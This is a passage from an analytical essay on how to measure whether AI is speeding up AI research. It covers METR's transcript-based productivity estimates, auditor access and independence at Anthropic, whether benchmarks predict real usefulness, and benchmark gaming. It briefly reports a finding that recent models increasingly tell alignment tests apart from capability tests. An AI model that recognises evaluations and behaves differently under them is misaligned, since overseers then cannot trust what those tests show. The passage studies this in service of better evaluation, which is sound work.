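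METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain. It checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were too high. People also use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, which made up about 47 percent of the estimated time in one small sample.

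The method is easy to scale up. METR's code, *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, converts transcripts to a common format, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. But more transcripts don't correct a biased judge, and people mostly give agents work they expect the agents to finish. A constant bias wouldn't distort the trend. To check whether the bias is constant, researchers could take a few hundred sessions and ask the users a month later whether the work had held up.

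### Auditors with inside access

Outside auditors can see projects that a company would never publish. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours of work, which would cost about $110,000 at $100 an hour. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

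Access alone doesn't make the evidence clear. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

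A more useful audit would draw 90 projects at random from the company's own list and follow them to the end. The auditor and the company would agree beforehand on a few numbers that the auditor could publish whatever the results. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even the reasons for crediting AI with the faster progress are redacted in METR's assessment.

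The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. A published random sample would partly answer this criticism, because a second auditor could follow the same projects and compare results.

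### Checking old benchmarks against later usefulness

Researchers could also take models released since 2023 and test whether their benchmark scores at release predicted how useful each model later proved. One analyst could do this in a few weeks from public data.

The record so far is discouraging. Adamczewski says OpenAI presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, but that its scores don't seem to match productivity statistics. Burnham thinks nobody should have expected a match, because the tasks are so self-contained.

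Such a study could mislead because almost every score and measure of use has risen since 2023, so any two of them will correlate. Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of that shared trend, but leaves few cases. Researchers could also measure the lag at several points in the past, as in the comparison with OpenAI's logs above. If records from several companies showed that the ability to do ten-minute, one-hour and one-day tasks reached ordinary work after similar delays, it would be reasonable to forecast a similar lag for longer projects.

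### Whether these tests would fill up as well

Developers can train on anything that evaluators publish. *How to game the METR plot* noted that METR's main task collection comes with a description of every task, so developers can see what to practise. Keeping tests secret only partly prevents this, because, according to Burnham, a company may happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden test.

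Evaluators can measure this effect by adding fresh projects to the panel in every round. If agents pass 60 percent of the old projects and 35 percent of equally hard new ones, training on the panel probably explains much of the difference. The projects should also be real. In a study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

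Training on open-ended projects might also work. If a model practised on some and then did well on new ones, that would matter just as much for the date of AGI, even though it wouldn't show that gains on checkable tasks had carried over.

Real-world economic and scientific results can't lose their value as evidence in the way that benchmarks do. A new drug that cures patients is a success however the developer trained the model that found it. But such results arrive slowly and have many causes. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Much of that apparent acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds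 up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Programs can often check results in those fields, so both hypotheses predict faster progress there. Progress in fields such as medicine and management would distinguish the hypotheses better. Large gains there by 2028 would be strong evidence against confinement, but because adoption may be slow, a lack of such gains would be only weak evidence against carry-over.
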